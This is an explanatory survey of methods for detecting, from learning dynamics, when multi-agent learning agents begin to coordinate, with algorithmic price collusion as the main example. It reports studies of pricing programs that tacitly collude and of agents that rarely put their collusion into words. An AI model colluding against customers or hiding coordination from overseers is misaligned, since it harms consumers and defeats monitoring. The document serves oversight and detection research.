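# Detecting the Onset of Coordination from Learning Dynamics

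## Coordination, its outcomes and its learning signals

In multi-agent learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Sometimes they begin to coordinate. Warehouse robots may divide the shelves among themselves, for example, or the pricing software of two rival shops may keep prices high. Researchers usually notice coordination from its results, such as a better score or a higher price. But an observer with access to the learning process can also track how random each agent's choices are, how its estimates of value change, and how well one agent's behaviour predicts another's while the agents learn. Detecting the onset of coordination from learning dynamics means using these data to identify when coordination begins, ideally before the results change.

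In the pricing case, two firms sell similar goods, and each lets a program set its prices. The program sees only market prices and its own profits. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied a simulated market of this kind. Nobody tells the programs to cooperate, and they cannot exchange messages, but they can still end up charging a supracompetitive price, meaning a price above the level that competition would produce. An observer, such as an engineer at one of the firms or an official at a competition authority, wants to detect that the programs have begun to coordinate before customers pay the higher price.

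### How the programs learn

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. For a pricing program, the situation might be last period's pair of prices, and the action is the next price. The reward is the number the agent learns to increase, here its profit. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes learning as a loop in which the agent observes the situation, acts, receives a reward and updates its policy based on it. A training run is the history of this loop, from an untrained and often random start to the point where the experimenter stops it. Two runs with identical settings but different random numbers can end differently, so experimenters do many runs.

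A seller finds out only what it earned at the price it actually charged. A program that always charged the price it currently rated best would learn nothing about the alternatives, so it has to try other prices now and then, at some cost in profit. This is exploration, and it has an odd relation to collusion. Frick goes through the arithmetic for a much-copied experiment that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. Each seller had 15 possible prices, which makes 225 combinations of last period's prices and a table of 3,375 cells, each holding an estimate of what one price is worth in one situation. Random pricing would visit every cell 20 times on average in 67,500 periods. The programs needed about a million. Frick's explanation is that a program cannot learn to collude while its rival prices at random. If the rival's price tomorrow has nothing to do with mine today, undercutting never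 brings punishment, and undercutting is what pays. Only when the rival's behaviour has become regular enough to react to past prices is there anything collusive to learn. (Frick's more modern algorithm can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six years at one price an hour.)

So in this kind of market, randomness must decrease before high prices can last, which is one reason to hope for an early signal in the learning data.

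The other complication is that each agent is part of the environment the others are learning in. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If A always plays rock, B should learn to play paper. But A is learning too, and once A moves away from rock, what B learned is out of date, even though the rules haven't changed. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) treats this changing environment as what distinguishes multi-agent learning from single-agent learning. Agents that each learn from their own reward and treat the others as part of the environment are called independent learners. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, they may never converge, because the standard proofs assume a fixed environment, but they often perform well enough in practice.

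Rewards also become hard to interpret. Maisonhaute and colleagues imagine two agents that gather resources for a shared score. One walks away from a resource just as the other picks one up, and the rise in the score reinforces the first agent's mistake. An observer has the same problem, because a jump in one seller's profit may come entirely from a change in the other seller's policy. The learning record of one agent can therefore mislead when studied on its own.

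### What counts as coordination

Malone and Crowston's 1994 survey, *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, treated coordination as the management of dependencies among activities, which is broad enough to cover a factory timetable. A narrower sense works better for learning agents, in which agents coordinate when their choices depend on one another in a way that serves a joint result. That result can be welcome (no collisions in a warehouse aisle) or harmful (high petrol prices).

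Collusion is coordination, at others' expense, among parties that are supposed to compete or act independently. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that it is hard to speak of a basic trading program intending to collude. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, quote the OECD's distinction between explicit collusion, where firms agree directly on a price, and tacit collusion, where each firm decides for itself but recognises that its fortunes depend on the others. Tacit collusion requires no agreement, and it is the only kind possible between two programs without a message channel.

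Prices can rise together without coordination. Chance correlations disappear with more data or more runs, but correlations produced by a common cause are more persistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* gives the example of two geysers that erupt at irregular times but nearly always together, which suggests a shared source underground. Prices at different petrol stations also have a common cause, the wholesale price of fuel. Common causes are easier to overlook in learning programs. Experimenters often reduce exploration on the same preset schedule for both programs, so both policies become less random together whether or not either program reacts to the other. As Hammond and colleagues put it, agents cannot work together without some correlation between their decisions, but the correlation does not prove that they are working together.

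One can learn more about coordination by intervening than by observing, either by cutting one program's price by hand to see whether the other responds or by separating the pair. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) trained pricing programs in pairs for two million steps, then switched off learning and matched each program with one from another run. The study's index of coordination was 0.669 for the original pairs and 0.134 for the new ones, a fall of 80%. The new partners had the same algorithm, market and training protocol, so if these shared conditions had kept prices high, prices should have stayed high after the swap. Most of the effect therefore depended on the particular pair rather than on a general tendency of each program to charge more.

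Some cases are hard to classify. Bichler and colleagues describe experiments in which pricing programs sometimes happened to explore prices in a correlated way, and prices ended up above the competitive level. The programs' learning processes were linked because each program's profit data depended on what its rival was trying at the same moment, but this is very different from a policy that responds to a rival's price cut. Whether it counts as coordination is arguable, and the answer could change a detector's false-alarm count.

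### Why look before the outcome changes

During training, an engineer can stop a run, change the settings or go back to a saved copy. These interventions get harder once the software sets prices in thousands of shops. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, suggest that authorities could test worrying algorithms in simulated scenarios before firms use them. In principle, an examiner running such a test could also watch the software learn.

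Outcome measures can also take a long time to show a change. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. In markets with two stations, margins rose by roughly 38% where both had adopted, relative to markets where neither had. The increase began only about a year after both stations had adopted, though this delay is approximate because the adoption dates are estimates.

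When the outcome does change, the cause may be unclear. Software could raise margins without weakening competition, by forecasting demand better or following wholesale prices more closely. Assad and colleagues had to argue against such explanations, partly on the grounds that stations with no local competitor saw no significant rise in margins. The same problem arises in teams that are meant to cooperate. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) found teams with nearly identical return (total reward) that coordinated in substantially different ways. They also warn against relying on measures of process alone, because agents that rarely get in each other's way may have divided the work well or may be idle.

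An observer also can't count on agents to say that they are coordinating. Rose (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, reports an environment where the agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

### Leading, coincident and more sensitive signals

A learning-dynamics signal is a quantity that an observer computes from the policies, value estimates or internal representations as they change during training. A price rise can follow a change in such a signal for different reasons, and the signal does not deserve the same credit in every case.

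A leading signal registers a change that really does come before any change in the outcome. The value table shows how this could work. When it isn't exploring, the program charges the price with the highest estimated value. Say the estimate for the competitive price stands at 10, while the estimate for a high price climbs from 8 to 9.9. All this time the program goes on charging the competitive price. Then the high price passes 10 and the program switches. Anyone reading the table had a warning that the prices did not contain. (The climb might also have stalled at 9.9, in which case the warning was false.)

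A coincident signal changes at the same time as the outcome, so it gives no advance warning. In German markets where both stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. Assad and colleagues found that the timing of this change was consistent with that of the margin increases. The reaction helps explain those increases, since better demand forecasts would not obviously produce it.

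A signal can also be a more sensitive measure of the same outcome. If a program charges either €1.50 or €1.90, and the probability of the higher price rises from 1% to 5%, the average price rises by 1.6 cents, while individual prices have a standard deviation of almost 9 cents. Someone who watches only the prices needs about 270 periods before the rise reaches three standard errors. Someone who reads the probability directly from the policy sees it at once. That may be well worth having, but the signal hasn't anticipated anything, because the program has already begun to charge more. A person with that much access could also freeze the policy, simulate a few thousand periods and calculate the average price. The practical difference between a sensitive signal and a leading one is that this check would also detect the rise here, but would find only competitive prices for the program whose estimate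 had reached 9.9.

Lead time is the interval between a signal's alarm and the first visible change in the outcome measure. Each end of the interval depends on a chosen threshold. In an invented run, the average price rises slowly, passing 10% above the competitive level at period 500,000 and 25% at period 600,000. A signal also rises slowly, crossing a low alarm threshold at period 450,000 and a high one at period 550,000.

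| | Price counts as changed at +10% | Price counts as changed at +25% |
|---|---|---|
| Low alarm threshold | 50,000 periods early | 150,000 periods early |
| High alarm threshold | 50,000 periods late | 50,000 periods early |

Every cell uses the same run and the same signal. A researcher could therefore get an impressive lead just by setting a high threshold for the price rise and a low one for the movement in the signal. The lead also depends on how onset, the time at which coordination begins, is defined. Onset can be dated by the price or by behaviour, such as the first reliable response to a rival's price cut, and the two dates may differ. A lead time therefore means very little unless the definition of onset and the thresholds are reported with it.

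Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay in detecting a change but produces more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of statistical methods for spotting a change as data arrive, describes this trade-off.

### What a fair test needs

Researchers have to fix the alarm rule in advance, including the choice of signal, the amount of smoothing, the threshold, and how long the signal must stay past it. This is because anyone who knows when the price rose in a finished run will nearly always find some fluctuation in the signal shortly before. Researchers can tune the rule on one batch of runs as long as they score it on another.

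A test also needs runs in which coordination never occurs, because a false alarm is an alarm in a run where coordination does not follow. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed as a standard measure for cases where nobody can assign probabilities to the time of the change.

An alarm based on falling randomness should also be tested on runs without coordination, because programs that learn to compete become less random too. Suppose 20 runs in 100 end in coordination, and the alarm sounds in all 20 but also in 40 of the other 80. It would look perfect if tested only on the 20 coordinating runs, but two out of three alarms would be false in use. The runs without coordination should also match the rest in algorithm, market and exploration schedule wherever possible, because otherwise the alarm may only be detecting a difference in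 set-up.

Finally, the signal must reveal coordination earlier than a closely monitored outcome measure does. Comparing a signal read at every update with a daily price average proves little. The outcome measure should have the same sampling rate, the same access to frozen policies and a threshold tuned to the same false-alarm rate. If the signal's lead then disappears, it was probably just a more sensitive measure, or it led only because the price was poorly monitored.

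The kinds of evidence available differ in what they let an observer see. Mathematical models treat the learning agents as a dynamical system, a set of equations whose variables are the agents' changing policies, and allow exact statements about behaviour near a tipping point. Ecologists and climate scientists have tried warning signals on real systems. Single networks that improve suddenly during training are a simpler case, with no second agent. Experiments with agents that train together, some of which invent a code to communicate, are closer to the case of the two sellers, and simulated pricing markets are the closest. Experimenters can repeat both kinds hundreds of times. Statistical screens for human cartels deal with real collusion but can use only prices and bids. Language-model agents fit least well, because they can coordinate during a conversation while their weights stay fixed,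 and it is not obvious what the learning dynamics would be in that case.

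## How the candidate signals are computed

Suppose each of the two sellers chooses between a high price (A) and a low price (B) every period. There are then only four combinations of prices, and most signals can be computed in one line of arithmetic.

### Signals from the policies and value estimates

Policy entropy measures how random an agent's choice is. If the policy gives action a the probability p(a) in some situation, then

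H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where the sum runs over the possible actions. A seller who tosses a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum with two actions. One who charges A 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and one who always charges A has zero. Anyone who can read the policy gets the exact number at every update. An outsider has to estimate the probabilities from a stretch of recent choices, which blurs the timing. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a sliding window of 200 rounds.

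Papadopoulos and Psannis's data also show how much an agent's entropy depends on the other agents in the game. In a repeated game about contributing to a common pot, a learner facing one fixed opponent ended training with an entropy of 0.083 bits. Learners in a group with a second learner and three fixed strategies still averaged 0.87 bits, which Papadopoulos and Psannis attribute to the two learners constantly disturbing each other. Low entropy also doesn't show that agents are communicating. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out that an agent that always sends the same message has low entropy too.

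Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the distance between two policies, P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),

where M is the average of the two. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 bit for policies with no action in common. If one seller charges A 90% of the time and the other 10%, their average is a coin toss, and the distance is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. (The better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite as soon as P includes an action that Q never takes, which is awkward for policies that have settled down.)

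An observer can measure the distance between the two sellers' policies in the same situation, or between one seller's current policy and its policy a thousand updates earlier. The second distance measures how fast a policy is changing, and if the two sellers' speeds of change rise and fall together, that is some evidence of policy synchronization. Similar policies are weak evidence of coordination because both sellers may have learned the same thing separately, and agents can also coordinate with very different policies. For example, two robots that have divided the shelves between them may never take the same action.

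The temporal-difference error is the gap between the value an agent expected and the value it received. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form for Q-learning, the method behind the pricing programs' value tables:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s, r is the reward, and the max term is the highest estimated value of any action in the next situation, s′. The discount factor γ, a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Suppose a seller's program values the high price at 100, earns 12 from it, and values its best option next period at 90. With γ = 0.9, the error is 12 + 0.9 × 90 − 100 = −7, so the program lowers its estimate for the high price by a fraction of 7.

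Errors can average zero and still be large, so the candidate signal is their variance. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calculates the variance v within each training episode and converts it into a stability index, S = 1 − v/v_max. The rationale is that when one agent changes its policy, the other's actions start to bring different results, which makes its expectations inaccurate. But random demand and exploration also raise the variance, and doubling all the rewards quadruples it. Yamaguchi's v_max is the largest variance across all the experimental conditions, so it is unknown during the first run. A live alarm would need a different reference value, such as one taken from the run's own early episodes.

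An observer can also track how slowly a quantity recovers from a disturbance, or how closely each value resembles the previous one (its autocorrelation), but the argument for using these measures comes from the theory of tipping points.

### Signals from the dependence between agents

Mutual information compares how often a pair of actions occurs with how often it would occur if the agents were independent:

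I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

Lowe and colleagues calculate mutual information by counting how often each combination occurs. It cannot exceed the entropy of either agent, so two sellers who have settled on charging A every period have zero mutual information, because there is nothing left to predict. The signal might therefore rise as coordination begins and fall to zero once it has succeeded.

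Mutual predictability turns the same idea into a forecasting contest. One predictor sees only a seller's own past, and another sees the rival's past as well. The signal is the average gain,

log₂ p(next action | own past, other's past) − log₂ p(next action | own past).

Unlike mutual information, this gain in prediction has a direction. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, used a language model as the predictor on 300 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. Knowing the persuader's words improved prediction of the other person's words by 1.70 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 0.05 bits in the other direction. If the predictors look back a single step and have the exact probabilities, the gain is the transfer entropy. Fitted predictors need to be scored on data they weren't fitted to, and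 a bad baseline predictor will make the gain look bigger than it is.

Riedl (2025) warns in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* that small samples inflate these measures. The problem is minor with two prices, but for two independent sellers with 15 prices each, the standard correction implies an excess of about 0.14 bits after 1,000 periods, enough to trigger a false alarm if the detection threshold ignores this bias.

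| Signal | Data required | Without access to the agents' internals |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | Action probabilities | Rough estimate from many actions |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Action probabilities of both policies | Rough estimate from many actions |
| Variance of temporal-difference error | Value estimates and rewards | Not available |
| Mutual information | Both agents' actions, ideally with the situation | Available |
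| Mutual predictability | Both agents' past actions | Available |

A competition authority that sees only prices is therefore mostly limited to the signals in the last two rows, while an engineer at one of the firms can read half of all the data.

### Three pairs of sellers

The signals can give conflicting results for the same pair. Suppose the pair has settled, and each seller independently charges A 90% of the time. Their prices match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of periods. Each seller's entropy has fallen to 0.47 bits, from 1 bit at the start of training, when both chose prices at random with equal probability. But the mutual information between their prices is still zero, because they choose independently.

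In a linked pair, each seller charges A half the time, but both charge A in 40% of periods, both charge B in 40%, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 10%. Each seller's entropy is still 1 bit. The mutual information between their prices is 0.8 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.28 bits.

The final example is a drifting pair of sellers. Each independently charges A with probability 0.1 for the first half of training and 0.9 for the second half. Over the whole run, the four price combinations have frequencies 0.41, 0.41, 0.09 and 0.09, which gives 0.32 bits of mutual information even though the sellers' choices are independent within each half.

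| | Settled pair | Linked pair | Drifting pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching prices | 82% | 80% | 82% |
| Entropy of each seller | 0.47 bits | 1 bit | 0.47 bits in each half, 1 bit pooled |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.28 bits | 0 in each half, 0.32 bits pooled |
| Correct guesses of one price, without and with the other | 90% and 90% | 50% and 80% | 90% and 90% in each half, 50% and 82% pooled |

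An alarm based on entropy would flag the settled pair and miss the linked pair. Mutual information classifies both pairs correctly, but it is highest for two unrelated sellers.

### Where the dependence comes from

Programs that randomize separately, each with its own random numbers, cannot produce the linked pair's table in one fixed situation. Once everything the two policies take as input is fixed (call it h₁ and h₂, including any remembered history), the probability of a joint choice is just a product:

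P(a₁, a₂ | h₁, h₂) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂).

Yamaguchi writes the behaviour of independent learners in this form, and it makes the mutual information exactly zero. Any dependence that an observer measures must therefore come from inputs or history that the agents share, or from pooling data over a period in which the policies changed. (Agents that share a random number generator, or that a central program controls jointly, are an exception.)

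The linked pair, for example, could arise from a shared cue. Suppose the wholesale price is equally likely to be up or down, and each seller charges A with probability 0.89 when it is up and 0.11 when it is down. Their prices then match 80% of the time, although neither seller reacts to the other. If the cue is instead last period's prices, the same table could reflect collusion. The drifting pair has the same mathematical structure, with the date as the cue. I don't think any formula for dependence can separate these cases from the table alone, because the tables can be identical.

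### Confounding by ongoing learning

The drifting pair is an invented case, but ordinary training produces the same effect. Papadopoulos and Psannis trained agents in separate runs, so that no influence could pass between them, and then tested pairs of them for influence. They compared each pair's transfer entropy with 200 values computed after shuffling the order of one agent's actions. Such a test should give false positives for about 5% of unconnected pairs. Over full training runs of 12,000 rounds, it gave false positives for all 2,000 pairs from the common-pot game and 1,999 of 2,000 from a coordination game.

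The agents explored less as training went on, so a rare action by one agent suggests an early round, when the other agent often took its rare action too. Shuffling destroys this link, so the real data stand out from the shuffled data. Giving each agent its own exploration schedule didn't help, and the error rate stayed at 100%. With constant exploration it was still 23.5%, because learning itself changes the policies. Ignoring small values didn't solve the problem either, because a cutoff high enough to remove every false link also removed 21.7% of the real ones.

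Dropping the first 8,000 rounds cut the error rate to 3.05% in the common-pot game and 11.8% in the coordination game. This is a poor remedy when the goal is to date an onset, because it discards the period in which coordination probably began. Papadopoulos and Psannis prefer to shuffle only within short blocks of training time, which preserves the drift in the shuffled data. With 32 blocks, the error rates were 5.25% and 5.50%, respectively.

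The block method also makes errors, at a rate of 9.8% with four learners in the common-pot game and 31.75% on artificial data that drifted quickly within a block. It can also miss real influence that is carried by a slow trend. It found 43% of such links, while dropping the early rounds found 57.5%. This is a concern for pricing, because two sellers who gradually raise their prices in response to each other might produce such a trend.

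### Freezing, swapping, shuffling and conditioning

An observer who can run a copy of the agents, even without being able to read their policies, can eliminate drift by switching off learning and letting the frozen policies play for many rounds. Any remaining dependence comes from shared inputs or history. Repeating this with copies saved throughout training would show how coordination changes over time without pooling different policies. This requires extra simulation and can only place the onset somewhere between two saved copies.

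Swapping partners shows whether an agent relies on the particular partner it trained with. In the pricing experiment, the coordination index fell by 80% after the swap. A swap can miss conventions that every run happens to learn, such as always keeping to the right, so a partner that acts at random is a useful second comparison.

Shuffles need only recorded data. Riedl uses two. The first shuffles the agents' identities, which breaks any lasting roles. The second shifts the agents' records relative to each other in time, which keeps each agent's own rhythm but breaks the alignment between them. The time shift does not protect against false positives while agents are still learning. Papadopoulos and Psannis tried a version of it on their unconnected pairs, and it still flagged 100% of them in one game and 98.2% in the other.

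Conditioning means calculating mutual information separately for each shared situation and then averaging. This removes the effect of a common cue like the wholesale price. It can also reveal dependence that disappears when the situations are pooled. Lowe and colleagues describe a game with new random payoffs every round, in which one agent truthfully announces its move and the other picks the best reply. The second agent always uses the announcement, but over many rounds each announcement precedes each reply equally often, so the pooled mutual information is zero.

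Conditioning on too many variables can hide collusion. If sellers collude by reacting to last period's prices, holding those prices fixed removes the dependence the observer is looking for. A sensible test would hold the wholesale price fixed and let the rival's last price vary.

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) replace one agent's action with alternatives and calculate how much the other agent's action probabilities change. On average, this change equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions in a given state. Calculating it requires the other agent's policy or a learned model of that policy. A large change does not necessarily indicate cooperation.

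### The controls in a predator-prey game

*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) applied most of these controls to two predators hunting two prey on a small grid. Each team learned over 200,000 episodes, either with a separate value table for each agent or with one shared table of joint actions. Four pairings of these methods and six settings for speed and stamina gave 24 combinations, each run ten times. A single predator could catch prey, so teamwork was optional.

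After training, the researchers froze the tables and replayed 500 episodes per run. They compared the trained predators with random ones facing the same trained prey, so that they wouldn't mistake the effects of the prey's habits for teamwork. They also paired each trained predator with a random partner, to test whether the trained pair achieved more than the sum of its members' separate contributions. Suppose two random predators make 2 captures per 100 steps, and either trained predator with a random partner makes 5. Each trained predator then adds 3 captures, so the trained pair should make 8 if neither predator helps the other. Only a rate above 8 suggests that they gain from each other. To count as coordinating, a pair had to pass this test and also catch prey together, or trap it from opposite sides, more often than random predators did.

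On the 5×5 grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of the 24 combinations, but they trapped prey from opposite sides less often in 21. The pair did better than the predators' separate contributions in only two combinations, and both cases disappeared when the predators always took their best move rather than moving randomly 10% of the time. On the 8×8 grid, no combination showed coordination. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey, without coordinating, would produce much the same pattern.

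Mutual information between the predators' moves was a poor signal of coordination. Atif and colleagues calculated it within matching situations and subtracted a shuffled baseline, but it still rose when both predators reacted to the same thing. On the 8×8 grid, it also rose when the software broke ties between equally rated moves by choosing the first on the list, a move to the right, as some versions did. Predators using this rule never coordinated, yet in all 12 combinations of method and setting they showed more dependence than predators that broke ties at random.

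The measurements cover only the finished agents, so they cannot show whether any signal would have changed before the hunting did. Because a lone predator could succeed, the agents also had little reason to coordinate, which makes the game a better test of false alarms than of early warning.

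## Theory: learning near a shift to coordination

The predator-prey experiment measured agents only after training. With equations, we can follow two learners through the shift itself by changing a condition in small steps and calculating, at each step, how the policies react to a disturbance and what the agents earn. In the simplest model, an early signal appears long before the results change, but small changes to the model can remove it.

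### From a learning rule to equations of motion

In a game where the situation never changes, the simplest version of the Q-learning update has one value estimate per action and a learning rate α, the fraction of each error that the agent corrects:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [r − Q(a)].

The agent then turns the estimates into probabilities. Under a common rule called Boltzmann exploration, the probability of action a is proportional to e^(Q(a)/T), where T sets how much the agent explores. With a large T the agent chooses almost at random, and with T near zero it nearly always takes the action it rates best.

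The reward in any one round is random because the other agent's choice is random. Sato and Crutchfield, in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, remove this randomness by assuming that the agents play many rounds for each change of policy. The policies are then practically constant while the rewards come in, so only the average reward matters, and this depends on the other agent's probabilities. For two actions, Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, arrive at

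dx/dt = x(1 − x) [ D(y)/T − ln( x/(1 − x) ) ],

where x and y are the two agents' probabilities of taking the first action, and D(y) is how much more that action earns on average than the second. The D term pushes x towards the better-paid action, and the logarithm pulls it back towards 50%. One unit of time is 1/α updates, or 100 updates if α is 0.01.

An equilibrium is a pair of policies at which both rates of change are zero. It is stable if the agents return to it after a small disturbance, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting policies that lead to it. A saddle point is an equilibrium that attracts from some directions and repels in others. It is like a mountain pass, where a ball can roll down from the ridge, almost stop, and then roll into either valley. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of the equilibria as a parameter such as T passes a critical value.

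Learners do not always settle into an equilibrium. Sato and Crutchfield's equations for rock-paper-scissors also produce cycles and chaos. But Kianercy and Galstyan prove that any amount of exploration rules out cycles in their two-action equations, so the agents always approach some equilibrium.

### A worked illustration

Two agents choose A or B in every round. Each earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Let m, the tilt, be an agent's probability of A minus its probability of B, so that 0 means a coin toss and 1 means always A. If agent 2 has tilt m2, then A earns agent 1 an average of m2 more than B does, and Boltzmann exploration turns this advantage into a tilt of tanh(m2/(2T)). Each agent moves towards its response to the other:

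dm1/dt = −m1 + tanh(m2/(2T))

dm2/dt = −m2 + tanh(m1/(2T)).

These equations are simplified for illustration, but they have the same equilibria as Kianercy and Galstyan's and the same recovery rates around m = 0.

When both agents toss coins, m1 and m2 are zero and nothing changes. For small tilts, tanh(z) is approximately z. Adding the two equations shows that a shared tilt decays at the rate 1 − 1/(2T), and subtracting them shows that a difference between the agents decays at the rate 1 + 1/(2T). Differences therefore disappear quickly at any level of exploration, but a shared tilt lasts longer as T falls, because each agent's tilt gives the other a reason to keep its own. The recovery time, in which a shared tilt shrinks to about 37% of its size, is 2 units at T = 1, 6 at T = 0.6 and about 51 at T = 0.51.

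This is critical slowing down. *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations* (Kato and Masuda, 2026) describes it as increasingly slow recovery from small disturbances as a system approaches a loss of stability. An observer doesn't have to disturb the agents, because randomness in learning constantly disturbs them. If small, independent random pushes act on both policies, the effects of pushes that happen to tilt both agents the same way last longer. The correlation between the two policies over time is then 1/(2T), which rises towards 1 as T falls to 0.5.

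The recovery rate reaches zero at T = 0.5. Below T = 0.5, a shared tilt grows, so the coin-toss equilibrium becomes a saddle point. Two stable equilibria also appear, one leaning to A and one to B. At T = 0.45, each agent takes its favoured action 76% of the time, and the two choose the same action in about 64% of rounds.

| Exploration T | Recovery time | Correlation of policies | Matching rate | Recovery time if A pays slightly more | Matching rate if A pays slightly more |
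|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.83 | 50% | 3.5 | 57% |
| 0.51 | 51 | 0.98 | 50% | 2.8 | 67% |
| 0.45 | 5 | 0.80 | 64% | 2.1 | 76% |

The matching rate, (1 + m1m2)/2, responds so late because it depends on the product of two small numbers. Suppose the random pushes alone would give each tilt a standard deviation of 0.01. At T = 0.51, slow recovery has increased this to 0.05, but the average matching rate is still only 50.13%. It would take more than a million rounds for this excess over 50% to reach three standard errors. Freezing the policies and simulating them wouldn't help, since they do match only about half the time. The signal therefore leads the outcome in the strict sense, because the agents' reaction to a disturbance changes before their results do.

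### What the lead depends on

The lead in this example is a distance in T, so the time it gives depends on the exploration schedule. If T falls by 0.0001 per unit of time, it takes 1,000 units to go from 0.6 to 0.5. Near T = 0.51, 1,000 units contain only about ten independent fluctuations, which is very few for estimating a correlation or a recovery time, and T would cross the whole range in that time. If T falls faster, for example from 0.6 to 0.45 within ten units, the slowing has no time to show.

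The noise also has to be small. If the pushes alone gave each tilt a standard deviation of 0.2 rather than 0.01, the matching rate would already be a few percentage points above 50% at T = 0.6. The pushes must be independent too, because a shock that affects both agents the same way makes their policies correlated at any level of exploration.

I think symmetry matters most. The last two columns of the table show what happens when the payoff is 1.1 for matching on A and 0.9 for matching on B. The agents lean towards A from the start, and the lean grows steadily as exploration falls. The recovery time peaks at about 3.5, when the matching rate has already risen to around 57%. This path has no critical point for the signal to precede. The two policies also drift in the same direction, which inflates their correlation, as it did for the drifting pair of sellers.

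This asymmetric case is more typical. Kianercy and Galstyan find that most two-action coordination games have a disconnected set of equilibria. In these games, the single equilibrium at high exploration continues smoothly into one of the coordinated outcomes as exploration falls. The sudden split at T = 0.5 requires a special balance between the rewards. Since training usually starts with high exploration and reduces it, many pairs of learners would move smoothly into coordination.

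False alarms are possible even when every assumption holds, because slower recovery shows only that a critical point is near, not that the agents will cross it. If the schedule stops at T = 0.55, the recovery time rises to 11 and the correlation to 0.91, but the matching rate stays at 50% for as long as the agents play.

Kato and Masuda simulated a related shift in larger groups of oscillators, which rotate at their own speeds but synchronize when the coupling between them is strong enough. They gradually raised the coupling on nine networks of 43 to 217 oscillators and monitored only three to five oscillators in each. The most successful signal was the variance of each oscillator's position around its average rotation. It gave an alarm before synchronization in practically all of the 900 runs when the oscillators were well chosen, at a median of 63% of the critical coupling, and in 82% when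 they were chosen at random. The variance of the group's overall synchrony gave an early alarm in every run when all the oscillators were monitored, but in at most 5% when only a few were.

This is encouraging for an observer who can see only some of the agents, but choosing the best oscillators required observing all of them when the coupling was already at 90% of its critical value. Every run was also approaching synchronization, so Kato and Masuda could not measure false alarms.

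### Exploration that rises and falls

Catastrophe theory is the branch of mathematics that classifies sudden jumps caused by gradual changes. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) use it in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* to work out what happens when agents raise and lower their exploration during learning.

One example is the Stag Hunt. Two agents who hunt a stag together earn 3 each, and two who hunt hares earn 1.5 each. An agent who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, while its partner gets 2 for a hare. When the agents explore little, two outcomes are stable: both hunt the stag, or both hunt hares. Hunting hares is safer in the sense that it pays more on average against a partner who picks at random.

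As a stag-hunting pair explores more, the stag equilibrium moves towards a saddle point until the two meet and disappear, which is called a saddle-node bifurcation. If both agents explore equally, this happens at T ≈ 0.36, according to the equilibrium condition for these rewards. Each agent still hunts the stag 82% of the time just before the bifurcation, but only 2% of the time at the one equilibrium left just after it. The agents keep hunting hares when exploration falls again, so the outcome depends on the path taken, which is called hysteresis. Leonardos and Piliouras find that enough exploration by just one of the agents can cause the switch from stag to hares.

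Recovery slows before this collapse, though late. The recovery time is 1.7 units at T = 0.30, 3.8 at T = 0.35 and about 8 at T = 0.36. But over the same range, the share of stag hunting falls from 95% to 85%, so an ordinary outcome measure would also give some warning.

Leonardos and Piliouras prove that, depending on the game, a period of exploration can leave the agents better or worse off by an arbitrarily large factor. In a game with ten actions per agent, they ran the agents from 100 different starting points. After exploration rose and fell once, all 100 runs ended at the same joint choice, which in this case was the best one. If the agents want to match but prefer different outcomes, the result can depend on when and how strongly each explores. An observer therefore cannot tell from the current level of exploration alone how close a pair is to a jump, or in which direction it would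 jump.

Critical levels of exploration also exist in larger games. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) derives the level above which Q-learners converge to a unique equilibrium, then checks it in simulations with two to five players and up to 50 actions. The theoretical level appears to be too high, so an alarm based on it would go off too early as exploration fell.

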